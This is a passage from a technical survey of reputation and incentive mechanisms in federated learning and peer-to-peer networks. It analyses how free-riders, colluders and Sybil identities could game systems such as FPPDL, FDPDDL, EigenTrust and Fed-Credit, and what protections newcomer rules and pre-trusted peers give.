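Fairness falls as the group grows, probably because each model depends more on other parties' updates and less on its owner's data. For comparison, Lyu and colleagues ran an older method in which the parties take turns to exchange values with a server. Its fairness correlation on the digits was between −0.97 and 0.14. All the parties end up with nearly the same model, so the correlation reflects tiny differences in accuracy.

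A high score doesn't show that contributors were rewarded. A group that never exchanged anything would get a perfect 1, since each party's final accuracy would equal its starting accuracy. In one four-party digit run of FPPDL, the parties started at 85.3%, 89.0%, 77.7% and 88.3% and finished at 88.7%, 91.9%, 81.6% and 91.2%. The correlation is 0.9997, even though the weakest party gained the most, 3.9 points, and the two strongest gained the least, 2.9 points each.

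Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *CYCle*, give a more extreme example. Two parties start with accuracies of 60% and 80% and finish at 70% and 70.1%. The stronger party loses almost ten points, but the fairness score is 1. Nandakumar also worked on FPPDL and FDPDDL, so this is partly the same team correcting its own work. They propose measuring gains instead, and aiming for a high average gain with a small spread between parties. By that standard the four-party run did well, with an average gain of 3.3 points and a spread of 0.5. But equal gains are a different goal from the original one of giving the large bank a reason to bring its good data.

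Tastan and colleagues also tested non-IID data, using their own system of mutual ratings. On small colour photographs split unevenly among five parties, the average gain was 9.6 points with the ratings and 6.9 when all peers had equal weight. In another test, one party held 60% of the data. Ordinary federated averaging produced a much higher average gain than the ratings (16.3 points against 2.8), but the large party did not gain from it, whereas every party gained with the ratings.

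### How low a rating leads to expulsion

Lyu and colleagues tested FPPDL with different expulsion thresholds, first in a group of four parties and then with a malicious fifth. Fairness and accuracy stayed fairly high when the threshold was between one third and two thirds of the average rating. Below that range, the malicious party could stay in the group. The collaboration collapsed within five rounds when the threshold equalled the average, and ended before the parties had exchanged any updates when the threshold was twice the average.

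The group can therefore expel only parties that do much worse than the rest. This protects honest parties that are merely weak, but it can also let free-riders stay.

### Free-riders

Lyu and colleagues simulated free-riders in FDPDDL who sent random labels in the first stage and random or carefully crafted values in the second. They report that the group usually expelled free-riders in the first stage and that none survived both stages, but they give no detection rates.

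The first-stage result is easy to believe for digits, where a random label matches the majority only about one time in ten, but harder to believe for Adult and Hospital, which have just two possible answers, so a coin flip matches the majority at least half the time. In a group of four, even if B and C match the majority on all of A's samples, the best case for the test, A's rating of the free-rider D is $0.5/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.20$, which is above FDPDDL's four-party threshold of 0.17. With 50 parties, the honest ones would have to match the majority on more than 77% of samples before D fell below the threshold. That seems doubtful for Hospital, where models trained alone were right only 54% of the time, although models that make the same mistakes can agree more often than they are right.

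The second stage does not catch a free-rider whose values don't affect accuracy. Suppose A's model is 90% accurate with everyone's values, and removing either B's or C's lowers that to 88%, while removing D's changes nothing. In the leave-one-out test, B and C score 0.52 and D scores 0.50. These scores hardly change A's ratings.

| Seller | Score | Old rating | Rating after one round | Rating after many rounds |
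|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.338 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.338 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.324 |

D's rating settles at nearly twice the threshold. Even if B and C got the highest possible score, about 1, D's would settle at 0.20. D would not run out of tokens either, although Lyu and colleagues expect free-riders to. If each seller offers 10,000 values and A has a budget of 30,000 tokens, A would buy about 9,700 values from D.

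Larger groups make this worse, because each party has less effect on the result. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, used groups of only 4 and 20 for this reason. With 50 parties in FDPDDL, a useless seller would fall below the threshold only if the other sellers' scores averaged more than 0.77. For that to happen, removing any one of those other sellers would have to cut accuracy from 90% to about 65%.

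A free-rider who sends large random values is easier to catch because these can damage the buyer's model, but the damage has to be severe before the buyer reports it. In the group of four, if B and C have no effect, D must cut accuracy from 90% to below 62%, round after round, before A reports it. The free-riders in the simulation probably failed the labelling test or sent values that did this much harm.

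### The GAN attacker

The other attacker in the FDPDDL tests tries to steal data. It joins the training and uses the improving model to train a generator that imitates another party's private examples. This GAN attack works only if the attacker and the victim hold different kinds of data, so Lyu and colleagues gave the victims the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker the digits 5 to 9.

The group expelled the attacker in most cases, usually in the first stage, before the attack had begun. The attacker got low ratings because it had never seen the digits 0 to 4 and could not label them. An honest party that held only the digits 5 to 9 would have done just as badly, so the test is better evidence of how the system treats unusual data than of whether it recognises an attack.

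### Good labels and bad updates

In FPPDL, a party can also label well while sending poisoned values hidden by the masks. Lyu and colleagues argue that such a party is unlikely to get a decent model or steal anyone's data. The first claim is doubtful, because the attacker needs a decent model to pass the labelling test, and its good ratings let it keep buying honest updates.

They suggest that each party could test the combined update on its own validation data, and that the system could shut down if a majority saw their accuracy fall. This would limit the damage without revealing who caused it, though a backdoor could still pass the test. The shutdown rule would also let one saboteur end the collaboration, which may be what a competitor wants.

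Lyu and colleagues designed FPPDL for companies that are curious about each other's data but follow the rules because they are legally liable. Newer systems for less trusting groups also have trouble with hidden attacks. Bouchiha and Blanc found in 2026 that backdoor attackers could keep reputations of up to about 0.85 out of 1 in AutoDFL, a blockchain design, when the parties' data were non-IID.

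### Two colluders among five

Neither paper simulates a colluding group. The examples that follow are made up and apply the papers' formulas to parties that coordinate.

Suppose A, B and C are honest and X and Y collude. A publishes 100 artificial samples. All five parties give the same label on 70 of them. On the other 30, the three honest parties give three different labels, and X and Y agree on a fourth. The most common label counts as correct, so X and Y's label is accepted on these 30 samples with only two votes.

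| Party | Labels that match the most common one | A's rating |
|---|---|---|
| B | 70 of 100 | 0.206 |
| C | 70 of 100 | 0.206 |
| X | 100 of 100 | 0.294 |
| Y | 100 of 100 | 0.294 |

A now wants to spend about 59% of its budget on X and Y, who would get 50% if the ratings were equal. X and Y could not sell quite that much at a sharing level of 0.1, but they can at 0.12. B and C stay above the threshold (0.167 in FPPDL and 0.133 in FDPDDL), so nobody is expelled and nothing looks wrong.

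Thirty samples in a hundred is realistic for a hard task. The simpler network read about 58% of house numbers correctly when a party trained it alone. If three such models made independent mistakes, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other nine digits, all three would give different answers on about 32% of samples. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would lower this figure.

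With only two possible labels, colluders need neither a model nor data. If X and Y are free-riders who send the same coin flips to A as labels in the Hospital task, their label wins the majority vote whenever at least one honest party agrees with it. If the honest models are right 54% of the time and their mistakes are independent, X and Y match the majority on 87% of samples, while each honest party matches it on 63%. The two free-riders again get about 58% of A's budget.

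How long the colluders' advantage lasts depends on the design. FPPDL repeats the labelling test every round, so colluders can keep their lead for as long as the honest models disagree, though it shrinks as those models improve. At 85% accuracy, the three honest models in the house-number example would give three different labels on only about 5% of samples. In FDPDDL, the labels count only at the start. If all four sellers are equally useful after that, the colluders' share of A's budget falls from 59% to 53% after one round and 51% after two.

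But two colluders can also cheat the leave-one-out test. X sends A a set of large, harmful values, and Y sends the same values with the opposite sign. Together they cancel out, so A's accuracy stays at, say, 90%. When A removes X's values, Y's remain and the accuracy drops to perhaps 30%. X therefore appears very useful and scores 0.98, and Y gets the same score for the same reason. If B and C contribute honestly and score 0.52 each, X and Y receive about 65% of A's budget without contributing anything useful. They can also stop cancelling each other out whenever they want to do damage.

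A Shapley value would largely avoid this mistake. X's values help only in groups that already include Y and do similar harm in groups that don't, so their average effect is close to zero. But A would have to test many more combinations.

### Three colluders among five

Three colluders have a majority, so they can get an honest party expelled just by reporting it, without manipulating any labels. Because ratings are private, nobody can check whether a report reflects a real rating.

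In one place, the FPPDL paper gives the required share as two thirds instead of a majority. With five parties that means four reports, one more than the three colluders can make themselves, but they can get the fourth from an honest party. Suppose only A and B are honest, and X, Y and Z agree on random labels for A's digit samples. Their three votes always win. B's labels match theirs about 10% of the time, so B gets a rating of 0.03 and A reports it in good faith. B would report A for the same reason.

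Once B has gone, A can buy only from colluders. In FPPDL, A also loses its privacy. The four remaining parties' secret numbers add up to zero, so X, Y and Z can work out A's number from their own and remove the mask from every update A sends them. In FDPDDL, the noise would still protect A's data to some extent.

### Is an honest majority enough?

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that malicious parties might collude to lower an honest party's rating or raise each other's, but they say FDPDDL can always detect this as long as most parties are honest. They offer no proof or experiment for this claim, and the example with two colluders contradicts it. In that example, three of the five parties are honest, but they don't vote together. To control the labelling test, a colluding group only needs to be larger than any set of honest parties that give the same answer.

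Neither FPPDL nor FDPDDL checks for collusion, for example by comparing parties' labels to find pairs that agree too often. Such a check would have to distinguish colluders from honest parties with similar data, and colluders could try to evade it by occasionally disagreeing on purpose.

Designs still commonly rely on honest participants. *DeRelayL* (2026), in which parties pass models along from round to round, relies on honest parties to notice cheating and continue with an honest branch of the blockchain. It also assumes that rational participants will behave well because they benefit more in the long run. In FPPDL and FDPDDL, however, honest parties may be unable to notice cheating, because they see only that some of their peers score well. *PoCQ* (2026) makes cheating easier to detect by publishing each vote with the values used to decide it.

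### Honest parties with unusual data

Parties do well in the labelling test when they agree with other parties, which helps colluders and hurts honest parties with unusual data. Lyu and colleagues consider this reasonable, even if the group expels such an honest party.

Suppose only one of five hospitals has treated a certain disease. It publishes artificial records of such patients, and the other four all make the same wrong diagnosis. Under the rules, the majority's label counts as correct, and the specialist hospital has only one vote in five, even on its own samples. It therefore has to give top ratings to the four hospitals that made the mistake. If it also has little experience with common diseases, all four will give it low ratings.

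In FDPDDL, labelling comes before the leave-one-out test, so the group may expel the specialist before anyone has tried its values. Reversing the order could help the specialist, because under the leave-one-out test a harmless seller stays in the group, and one that helps even a few buyers can earn more from them.

Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, criticise this approach after reviewing 121 papers. A party may have little or noisy data because it has few resources or serves a minority, and if it gets a worse model as a result, its patients or customers suffer. They also point out that researchers who study defences against attackers usually treat excluding an honest party as an error to correct, whereas those who study how to reward contributions tend to call it fair. Of the 26 papers they found on fairness in rewarding contributions, only one reported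 experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

A party can also be valuable in ways that agreement and accuracy don't measure. Pejo scored each party by its effect on the model's accuracy, equal treatment of demographic groups, tolerance of noisy inputs and resistance to inputs designed to fool it. The four scores were largely unrelated, so a hospital that looks useless in FDPDDL's accuracy test could still make the model fairer to a minority.

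Later systems handle unusual data in several ways. Younesi and colleagues reduce a distrusted party's weight instead of excluding it, partly to keep the model diverse, though a party with a permanently low weight still has little influence. *MURIM* (2025), an incentive scheme, removes parties but seems to choose them better. With non-IID images of clothing, it removed an average of 28 of 30 dishonest parties and no honest ones, and with IID data it removed all 30 dishonest parties.

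Tastan and colleagues replace the majority vote with ratings that each party works out for itself. A party has its peers make predictions for its training examples, which stay encrypted. It then checks whether learning from a peer's predictions would change its model in the same direction as learning from the true labels. The closer the match, the higher the rating, and the more often the party shares its knowledge with that peer. A specialist may still get low ratings from most of the others, but they cannot vote it out, and colluders cannot change the labels that a party checks predictions against. Every few rounds, every party must share with all the others, which gives a low-rated peer a chance to recover. The encryption requires a lot of computation, so the method is only practical for groups of fewer than ten.

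## Newcomers and false identities: lessons from file-sharing networks

A majority vote like the one in FPPDL counts identities, so it protects a group only if each member has just one. That is a fair assumption for five banks that know each other, but not for a network that anyone may join. Researchers met this problem in the early 2000s in file-sharing networks, where strangers' computers, called peers, sent each other music and programs. Some of the files were fakes or carried viruses, so researchers designed ways for peers to rate one another. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes these networks' vulnerability to their lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

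### EigenTrust: praise counts for more from a trusted rater

The best-known design comes from Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). Each peer $i$ keeps a tally $s_{ij}$ for every peer $j$ it has downloaded from: the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. It sets negative tallies to zero and divides by the total:

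$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}$$

Every peer's ratings add up to one, as they do in FPPDL, so nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous scores. But this also means that a stranger and a known cheat both get a rating of zero.

In FPPDL each party acts on its own list. EigenTrust merges the lists into one global score per peer, and weights each rating by the rater's own score. If $t_i$ is the current score of peer $i$, the next score of peer $j$ is

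$$t_j^{\text{new}} = \sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i$$

EigenTrust starts by giving every peer an equal score, then recalculates the scores until they stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten repetitions. The final scores form an eigenvector of the table of ratings, which gives the method its name.

Take four peers with these normalised ratings:

| Rater | Rates A | Rates B | Rates C | Rates D |
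|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The scores develop as follows:

| Peer | Start | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.313 | 0.266 | 0.286 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.313 | 0.266 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.413 | 0.357 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.071 |

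D gives all its praise to C. In the first step this contributes 0.25 to C's score, because D has a quarter of the total. By the end D's score has fallen to 0.071, so its praise contributes only 0.071.

A peer that calculated its own score could lie about it, so several other peers calculate each score, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. Kamvar and colleagues note that a colluding group with more than 40% of the network could influence these votes.

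### A ring of peers, with and without pre-trusted peers

Suppose two more peers, X and Y, join and rate only each other. D once got a good file from X, so it splits its praise equally between C and X. At every step, half of D's score goes to X, and X and Y pass nothing back to the other four peers. X and Y eventually hold the entire total and the other four have nothing, however small the share D gives X.

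EigenTrust prevents this with pre-trusted peers, a few members whom the network trusts from the start, such as its designers. At each step they receive a fixed share $a$ of the total:

$$t_j^{\text{new}} = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i + a\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of peer $j$ among the pre-trusted peers and is zero for everyone else. A peer that has no ratings to give also defaults to trusting them. If A is the only pre-trusted peer and $a = 0.2$, the result is very different:

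| | A | B | C | D | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pre-trusted peers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 between X and Y | |
| With A pre-trusted | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.262 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.037 |

The ring now loses a fifth of its score at every step and gains only what D sends it, so its total settles at 0.084. Adding a thousand more fakes that praised only each other would not raise that total, and they would all have to share it. X still benefits from the ring, because it would have had only 0.018 without an accomplice.

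In the simulations, the malicious peers gave one another high ratings and uploaded only fake files. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose their sources at random, compared with about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Honest peers supplied some of the remaining fakes by mistake.

Attackers did better when they divided the work. Some peers, which Kamvar and colleagues call spies, uploaded only genuine files and used the reputation they earned to praise accomplices who uploaded only fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, the group could cause roughly 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when the same peers mixed genuine files with fakes. Spies exploit EigenTrust's assumption that a peer with good files also rates others honestly. In joint training, a party could likewise send excellent updates and lie in its ratings.

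The pre-trusted peers are also a small central authority. Kamvar and colleagues stress that these peers must not belong to a colluding group, but leave open how to choose them. A consortium of hospitals could appoint its founders to the role, but the choice is harder to justify in an anonymous network.

### One party can always pose as several

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term "Sybil attack" and examines whether strangers can establish, without a central authority, that two identities belong to different parties. It assumes conditions that favour the defenders, in which every message arrives, encryption works, and nobody can block anyone else. Even then, a newcomer can prove only that it has resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Two identities count as distinct if together they do something that one party could not.

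Douceur proves four limits, each with a short argument:

- An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest party can pass as $\rho$ parties, since the test must be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- If the tests do not all take place at the same time, one attacker can pass as any number of parties. It finishes one test and uses the same computer for the next.
- Suppose newcomers can get in when $q$ existing members vouch for them. Then $q$ dishonest members can admit unlimited fakes. For $q = 2$, a single attacker with the resources of three weak parties is enough, because it can first pass the test under several names and then vouch for the rest.
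- If the honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of $q$ members. With 1,000 honest members and $q = 10$, that makes 100 identities.

To keep out false identities without an authority, a network would need members with nearly equal resources, would have to test them all at the same time, and would need more members to vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest members. Douceur considers this unrealistic at large scale, and joint training looks no easier, since its participants range from phones to data centres.

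In experiments with OpenCLAW-Nexus, requiring newcomers to solve a computational puzzle gave little protection against false identities. Jia and colleagues added 300 false identities to a network of 1,000 honest computers that voted on whether to accept new versions of a model. In one variant, each new identity first had to do five seconds of computing, which adds up to 25 minutes on a single processor for all 300. With this puzzle, the network made the right decision 62.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% when it weighted votes in proportion to reputation.

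Testing data instead of computing power would not prevent false identities, because data are easy to copy. An attacker with one good dataset can train one good model and use it to pass a quality test under any number of names, even if all the tests happen at once. Data would otherwise be the more natural thing to test, since they are what a party is supposed to bring.

### No symmetric score is safe from Sybils

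A reputation system might tolerate fake identities but try to make them useless. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines when this is possible. The paper treats a network as a graph, with an arrow for each rating, and a reputation function as a rule that turns the graph into scores. An attacker may add identities and any ratings among them, but cannot forge ratings from honest peers. The function is Sybil-proof if doing this never gives any of the attacker's identities a better score or rank than the attacker had before.

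A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows and gives no identity a special role. Cheng and Friedman prove that no useful symmetric function is Sybil-proof. In their proof, an attacker copies the whole network. In the four-peer example, D could create four fakes, A′, B′, C′ and D′, that rate one another as the originals do. The graph now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give C′ the same score as C. D, which was last, now owns an identity that ties for first place. Basic EigenTrust, with its equal starting scores, gives C and C′ 0.179 each.

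The attack fails when A is pre-trusted, because no chain of ratings leads from A to the copies, so all four copies get zero. This protection depends on EigenTrust treating A differently from other identities. If it divided the fixed 0.2 equally among all identities, it would be symmetric again, and a closed ring of 12 fakes beside the four peers would hold at least three quarters of the total.

Asymmetric functions can do better if they measure trust along paths from a chosen starting point, which may be a pre-trusted peer or whoever is asking. Maximum flow, for example, treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much can flow from the starting point to a given peer. From A, at most 0.2 can reach X, because all the flow has to pass through C's rating of D. Flow to X's fakes has to pass through X, so none of them can score more than 0.2 either.

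That protects scores but not ranks, because a peer can still overtake a rival by withdrawing its praise if part of the rival's flow passes through that peer. Cheng and Friedman show that scoring each peer by its single best path also prevents this, since any peer whose best path runs through another already scores no higher than that other peer.

Traupman says in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that a reputation system can resist Sybils only if its reputations are fully personalised. The local ratings in FPPDL and FDPDDL look like a good choice by this standard, but their labelling test makes them vulnerable to Sybils again, because it treats the answer given by most identities as correct.

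A Sybil-proof score is not enough to protect model averaging. It limits the score of an attacker's best single identity, but the attacker's influence on the average is the sum over all its identities. Under maximum flow, a hundred fake identities behind X could each score 0.2. A training system would have to cap their combined weight, as EigenTrust does by using pre-trusted peers.

### Why newcomers have to pay

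An attacker can also use its identities one after another. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* with a repeated game. In each period, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the players. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free. Players occasionally cheat by mistake.

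If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When players can change names freely, a cheat can gain a point and come back as a newcomer. Everybody could stop cooperating after any offence, which would deter cheating, but a single mistake would then end cooperation across the network. A more stable arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a large population and very few mistakes, an established player has to cheat about 58% of the newcomers it meets.

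Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better. In a large population with rare mistakes, the best average payoff per period is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

where full cooperation would give 1. The proof has two steps. Established players must expect to do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating and starting again. The cheapest way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer ends up 2 points worse off and the other player 1 point better off, so a gap of 3 costs the group only 1. If newcomers merely held back from cooperating with each other for a while, the group would lose value and nobody would gain it.

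Making newcomers wait loses more value when turnover is higher. In a game between random pairs of players, the group loses about 0.5% of the possible value if 1% of players leave per period, and 11% if 20% leave. Joint training is not such a game, so these percentages do not carry over, but the loss should still grow with turnover. Hospitals that stay together for years should lose little by making newcomers wait, while a network of phones that come and go should lose much more.

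### What current systems give a newcomer

Many designs for joint training set a starting score without discussing whether a participant might rejoin under a new identity to get it again. *Fed-Credit* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a central server that starts every party at 1. After each round, the server compares each party's model with the combined one and mixes the similarity into the party's old score with a weight of 0.1. It then subtracts the lowest score from every score. After the first few rounds, the scores almost entirely determine how much each party's model counts in the combined one.

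Because of the subtraction, a fresh score of 1 can outweigh a long good record. Suppose nine honest parties have a similarity of 0.9 and an attacker has 0.1. After ten rounds, the honest parties each have a score of 0.52 and the attacker has zero. If the attacker then replaces its old identity with a new one, which starts at 1, the new identity gets about 18% of the total weight, against 9% for each honest party. After that round the honest parties have the lowest scores, so the subtraction sets all nine to zero and leaves the newcomer with all the credibility. An honest latecomer would take over the model in the same way. Chen and colleagues used the same ten parties throughout their tests, so the problem could not arise there, but the starting value would be dangerous in a group that people can join later.

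*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2024) describes a system, FPP, that also starts everyone at 1. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so it judges each round as a whole. If the model gets much worse, the server restores the previous version and multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in that round by 0.85. After a good round it multiplies by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Reputation affects who gets picked for later rounds. A party that spoils ten rounds in a row falls to 0.20, but it can return to 1, level with the most reliable members, by taking a new name. A more patient attacker can keep its name, because one good round makes up for one bad one (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02).

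PoCQ and OpenCLAW-Nexus start newcomers at a reputation score of 0.5, and PoCQ can also suspend parties. Under OpenCLAW-Nexus's two counts, an honest latecomer's score rises to 0.67 after one round and 0.87 after five if every verdict is right. But in the deployment by Jia and colleagues, honest and unreliable parties took about 50 rounds to separate clearly, and until then the weighting worked about as well as plain averaging. An attacker who changes names every few rounds can stay in this early phase indefinitely.

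A starting reputation of 0.5 also does little to limit a large group of fake identities. If 1,000 honest members have reputations of 0.85 and 300 fakes have 0.5, the fakes hold 15% of the reputation-weighted vote, compared with 23% if every identity counted equally. The extra restrictions that OpenCLAW-Nexus places on new identities therefore matter more than the starting value.

EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero. Stokkink and co-authors (2020) also require reputation to start from nothing, although they allow a system to give some well-known identities a head start. Starting at zero means a cheat gains nothing by taking a new name, but a newcomer can't earn a reputation if nobody ever chooses it. EigenTrust therefore gives each download a 10% chance of going to a peer with a score of zero, but an attacker can take most of these downloads by adding fake peers. If ten honest newcomers share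 the 10%, each gets one download in a hundred. If an attacker adds 1,000 fakes, each honest newcomer gets about one in ten thousand.

FPPDL sets no fixed value and makes every party take its labelling test. A free-rider without a model must retake the test under each new name, but an attacker with a decent model can pass it as often as it likes and receive a new stock of points each time. In the earlier example, the weak contributor's balance settled at about 23,200 points, and a new identity would bring it back to 30,000.

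An honest latecomer may struggle with this test because it has trained alone while the others have trained together. For the simpler network on house numbers, training alone gives about 59% accuracy and training together gives about 86%. If the established members label with their current models, the latecomer would match the majority about two thirds as often as they do, which is roughly the threshold for expulsion.

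| Start | What a cheat gets from a new name | What an honest latecomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in Fed-Credit | More weight than any honest party | Nothing |
| 1, as in FPP | The same standing as the best members | Nothing |
| 0.5, as in OpenCLAW-Nexus | More than half a good member's weight | Reduced weight at first, and a waiting period for sensitive jobs |
| 0, as in EigenTrust | A share of the 10% reserve | A long wait, especially if fakes fill the reserve |
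| Labelling test, as in FPPDL | Another attempt and new points | The risk of failing against better-trained members |

### When reputation decides who gets to earn more

The 10% reserve in EigenTrust deals with a feedback loop. Kamvar and colleagues first had peers always download from the highest-scoring source. In a network of 20 honest peers, one became the source for nearly everything it could supply. A different peer came to dominate each time they repeated the experiment, so luck mattered more than quality. Choosing sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores, kept out fakes equally well and spread the load much better. The busiest peer then served 8% of requests.

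OpenCLAW-Nexus has a similar loop. Before each round, the party that starts it gives every candidate a selection score:

$$s = 0.4\,\text{hardware} + 0.2\,(1 - \text{load}) + 0.1\,(1 - \text{delay}) + 0.3\,\text{reputation}$$

A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 scores 0.105 points lower than an established member at 0.85, and needs a hardware score 0.26 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make up the difference. If enough established members have equal hardware and the system always picks the top scorers, the newcomer never trains, so its work is never judged and its reputation stays at 0.5.

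Reputation also affects whether others know the newcomer exists. Each computer keeps a limited list of contacts, and when the list is full, a new contact needs a reputation 0.15 higher than an existing one's to replace it. A newcomer can therefore replace only members with a reputation below 0.35. Overloaded computers drop messages from low-reputation senders first.

The network as a whole benefits when reputation helps determine which parties are selected for training. With 20% of parties unreliable, 91.9% of training rounds succeeded when selection took reputation into account, compared with about 83% when it considered only hardware and 71.8% when it was random. But Jia and colleagues found that giving reputation a weight above 0.3 made the results worse, because it penalised newcomers too heavily.

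There is also some evidence against a complete lock-in. In one run of 100 rounds, with 100 of 200 parties training in each, the busiest party trained 56 times, compared with an average of 50. The work was clearly shared widely, perhaps because busy computers lose points for their load. But these parties seem to have started together, so the run is weak evidence about how someone who arrives in round 80 would fare. Reserving some places for newcomers would help, provided that an attacker can't fill them all with fake identities.

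### Deposits, membership checks and probation

An entry fee makes the newcomer's cost explicit. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the fee costs the group nothing overall if the members share the proceeds, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. Suppose each player expects to earn 10 points over its time in the network, and some players value money a hundred times less than others. A fee that stops the rich from cheating and rejoining has to be worth at least 1 point to them. The same fee is worth at least 100 points to the poor, far more than they expect to earn, so they stay away. In joint training, a fee that is trivial for a large bank could exclude a small clinic whose data is needed to train the model.

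Honest members get their deposit back, but someone has to decide who forfeits theirs. That is easy when a party fails to deliver an update it has sold, but much harder when the update is delivered and turns out to be harmful, because updates from honest parties with unusual data can look harmful too. Networks that require a stake to join have the same problem.

The most direct defence against Sybils is to verify each participant's identity before admission. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that certification by a trusted authority is the most commonly cited solution, and the only one that could eliminate the attack completely. But somebody has to check, usually by hand or in person, that each applicant gets only one identity, and has to cancel lost or stolen identities. This is manageable for thirty hospitals but expensive for a million phones. Certification also doesn't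 stop verified members from colluding.

A community can check its members' identities without learning who is behind each name. Friedman and Resnick propose an authority that issues each person one permanent pseudonym per community. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a chosen pseudonym inside, and the authority checks the applicant's identity and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the applicant has a certified pseudonym that the authority has never seen. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation without dues or fees. The applicant should wait before using the pseudonym, because the authority could otherwise guess whose it is from the timing. More recently, *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines verified pseudonyms as a remedy for abuse in online communities.

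Probation requires neither money nor an authority. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, newcomers must wait 100 cycles before they can cast important votes or coordinate averaging, and a second rule requires about twelve rated rounds before any sensitive job. This slows down a cheat who keeps changing names, but also delays honest newcomers. It is much weaker against an attacker with many identities, because 300 of them can wait through the same 100 cycles. Requiring useful work during the wait makes the attack harder only if each identity has to do its own work, and an attacker may be able to send slightly altered copies of a single update. Jia and colleagues also leave open what happens when a party behaves well only until it has earned a reputation and then attacks.

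## Ratings carried from task to task, and workers who turn hostile later

In FPPDL and FDPDDL, the parties that want the model also own the data, but in a mobile network the data often belongs to others. A navigation company might hire a few hundred cars to train a traffic model this week and a different few hundred next month, and it would like to know how each car behaved in other companies' tasks. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) proposed a shared record for this purpose in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*. Only the task publishers, the companies that commission training, give ratings. They rate the workers, which are the phones and vehicles that do the training, and share the ratings on a blockchain.

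### Hiring on past record

A publisher announces what data it needs, and devices apply. The publisher calculates each applicant's reputation, selects those above a threshold it sets as workers, and then runs ordinary federated learning with itself as the server. In every round, it checks each worker's update and records the interaction as good or bad. After the task, it signs its records and opinions and sends them to a consortium blockchain, a permissioned ledger run by a few pre-selected computers, in this case roadside units and base stations.

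The publisher detects lazy workers by comparing their computing time, which secure hardware verifies, with the amount of data they were supposed to train on. To detect poisoning, it tests whether an update makes the model worse if the workers hold similar data, and otherwise uses FoolsGold, which looks for workers whose updates are suspiciously alike. Workers' reputations depend entirely on the results of these checks. Kang and colleagues list better checks for non-IID data as an open problem.

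### Belief, distrust and uncertainty

To turn the verdicts into a score, the publisher uses subjective logic, a method of reasoning with opinions that leave room for doubt. An opinion about a worker has three parts that add up to one: belief $b$, distrust $d$ and uncertainty $u$. After $\alpha$ good and $\beta$ bad interactions,

$$b = (1-u)\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad d = (1-u)\,\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

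and the reputation is

$$T = b + \gamma u$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the doubt counts in the worker's favour. Kang and colleagues set $u$ to the share of data packets that get lost between worker and publisher.

Suppose a worker has had seven good interactions and three bad ones, a tenth of its packets get lost, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Belief is 0.63, distrust 0.27 and uncertainty 0.10, so the reputation is 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.68.

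Packet loss is an odd measure of uncertainty because subjective logic normally ties uncertainty to the amount of evidence, so that an opinion based on one interaction is far less certain than one based on a hundred. Here, a worker with one good round gets the same reputation as a worker with a hundred good rounds if their connections are equally reliable.

The full scheme also gives interactions different weights. The values come from *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), where vehicles rate roadside units to decide which should run a blockchain. An interaction is recent if it happened within the last three days.

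| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Older | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

The 2019 article states that good interactions weigh more, but it takes its settings from the 2018 paper, in which bad ones do.

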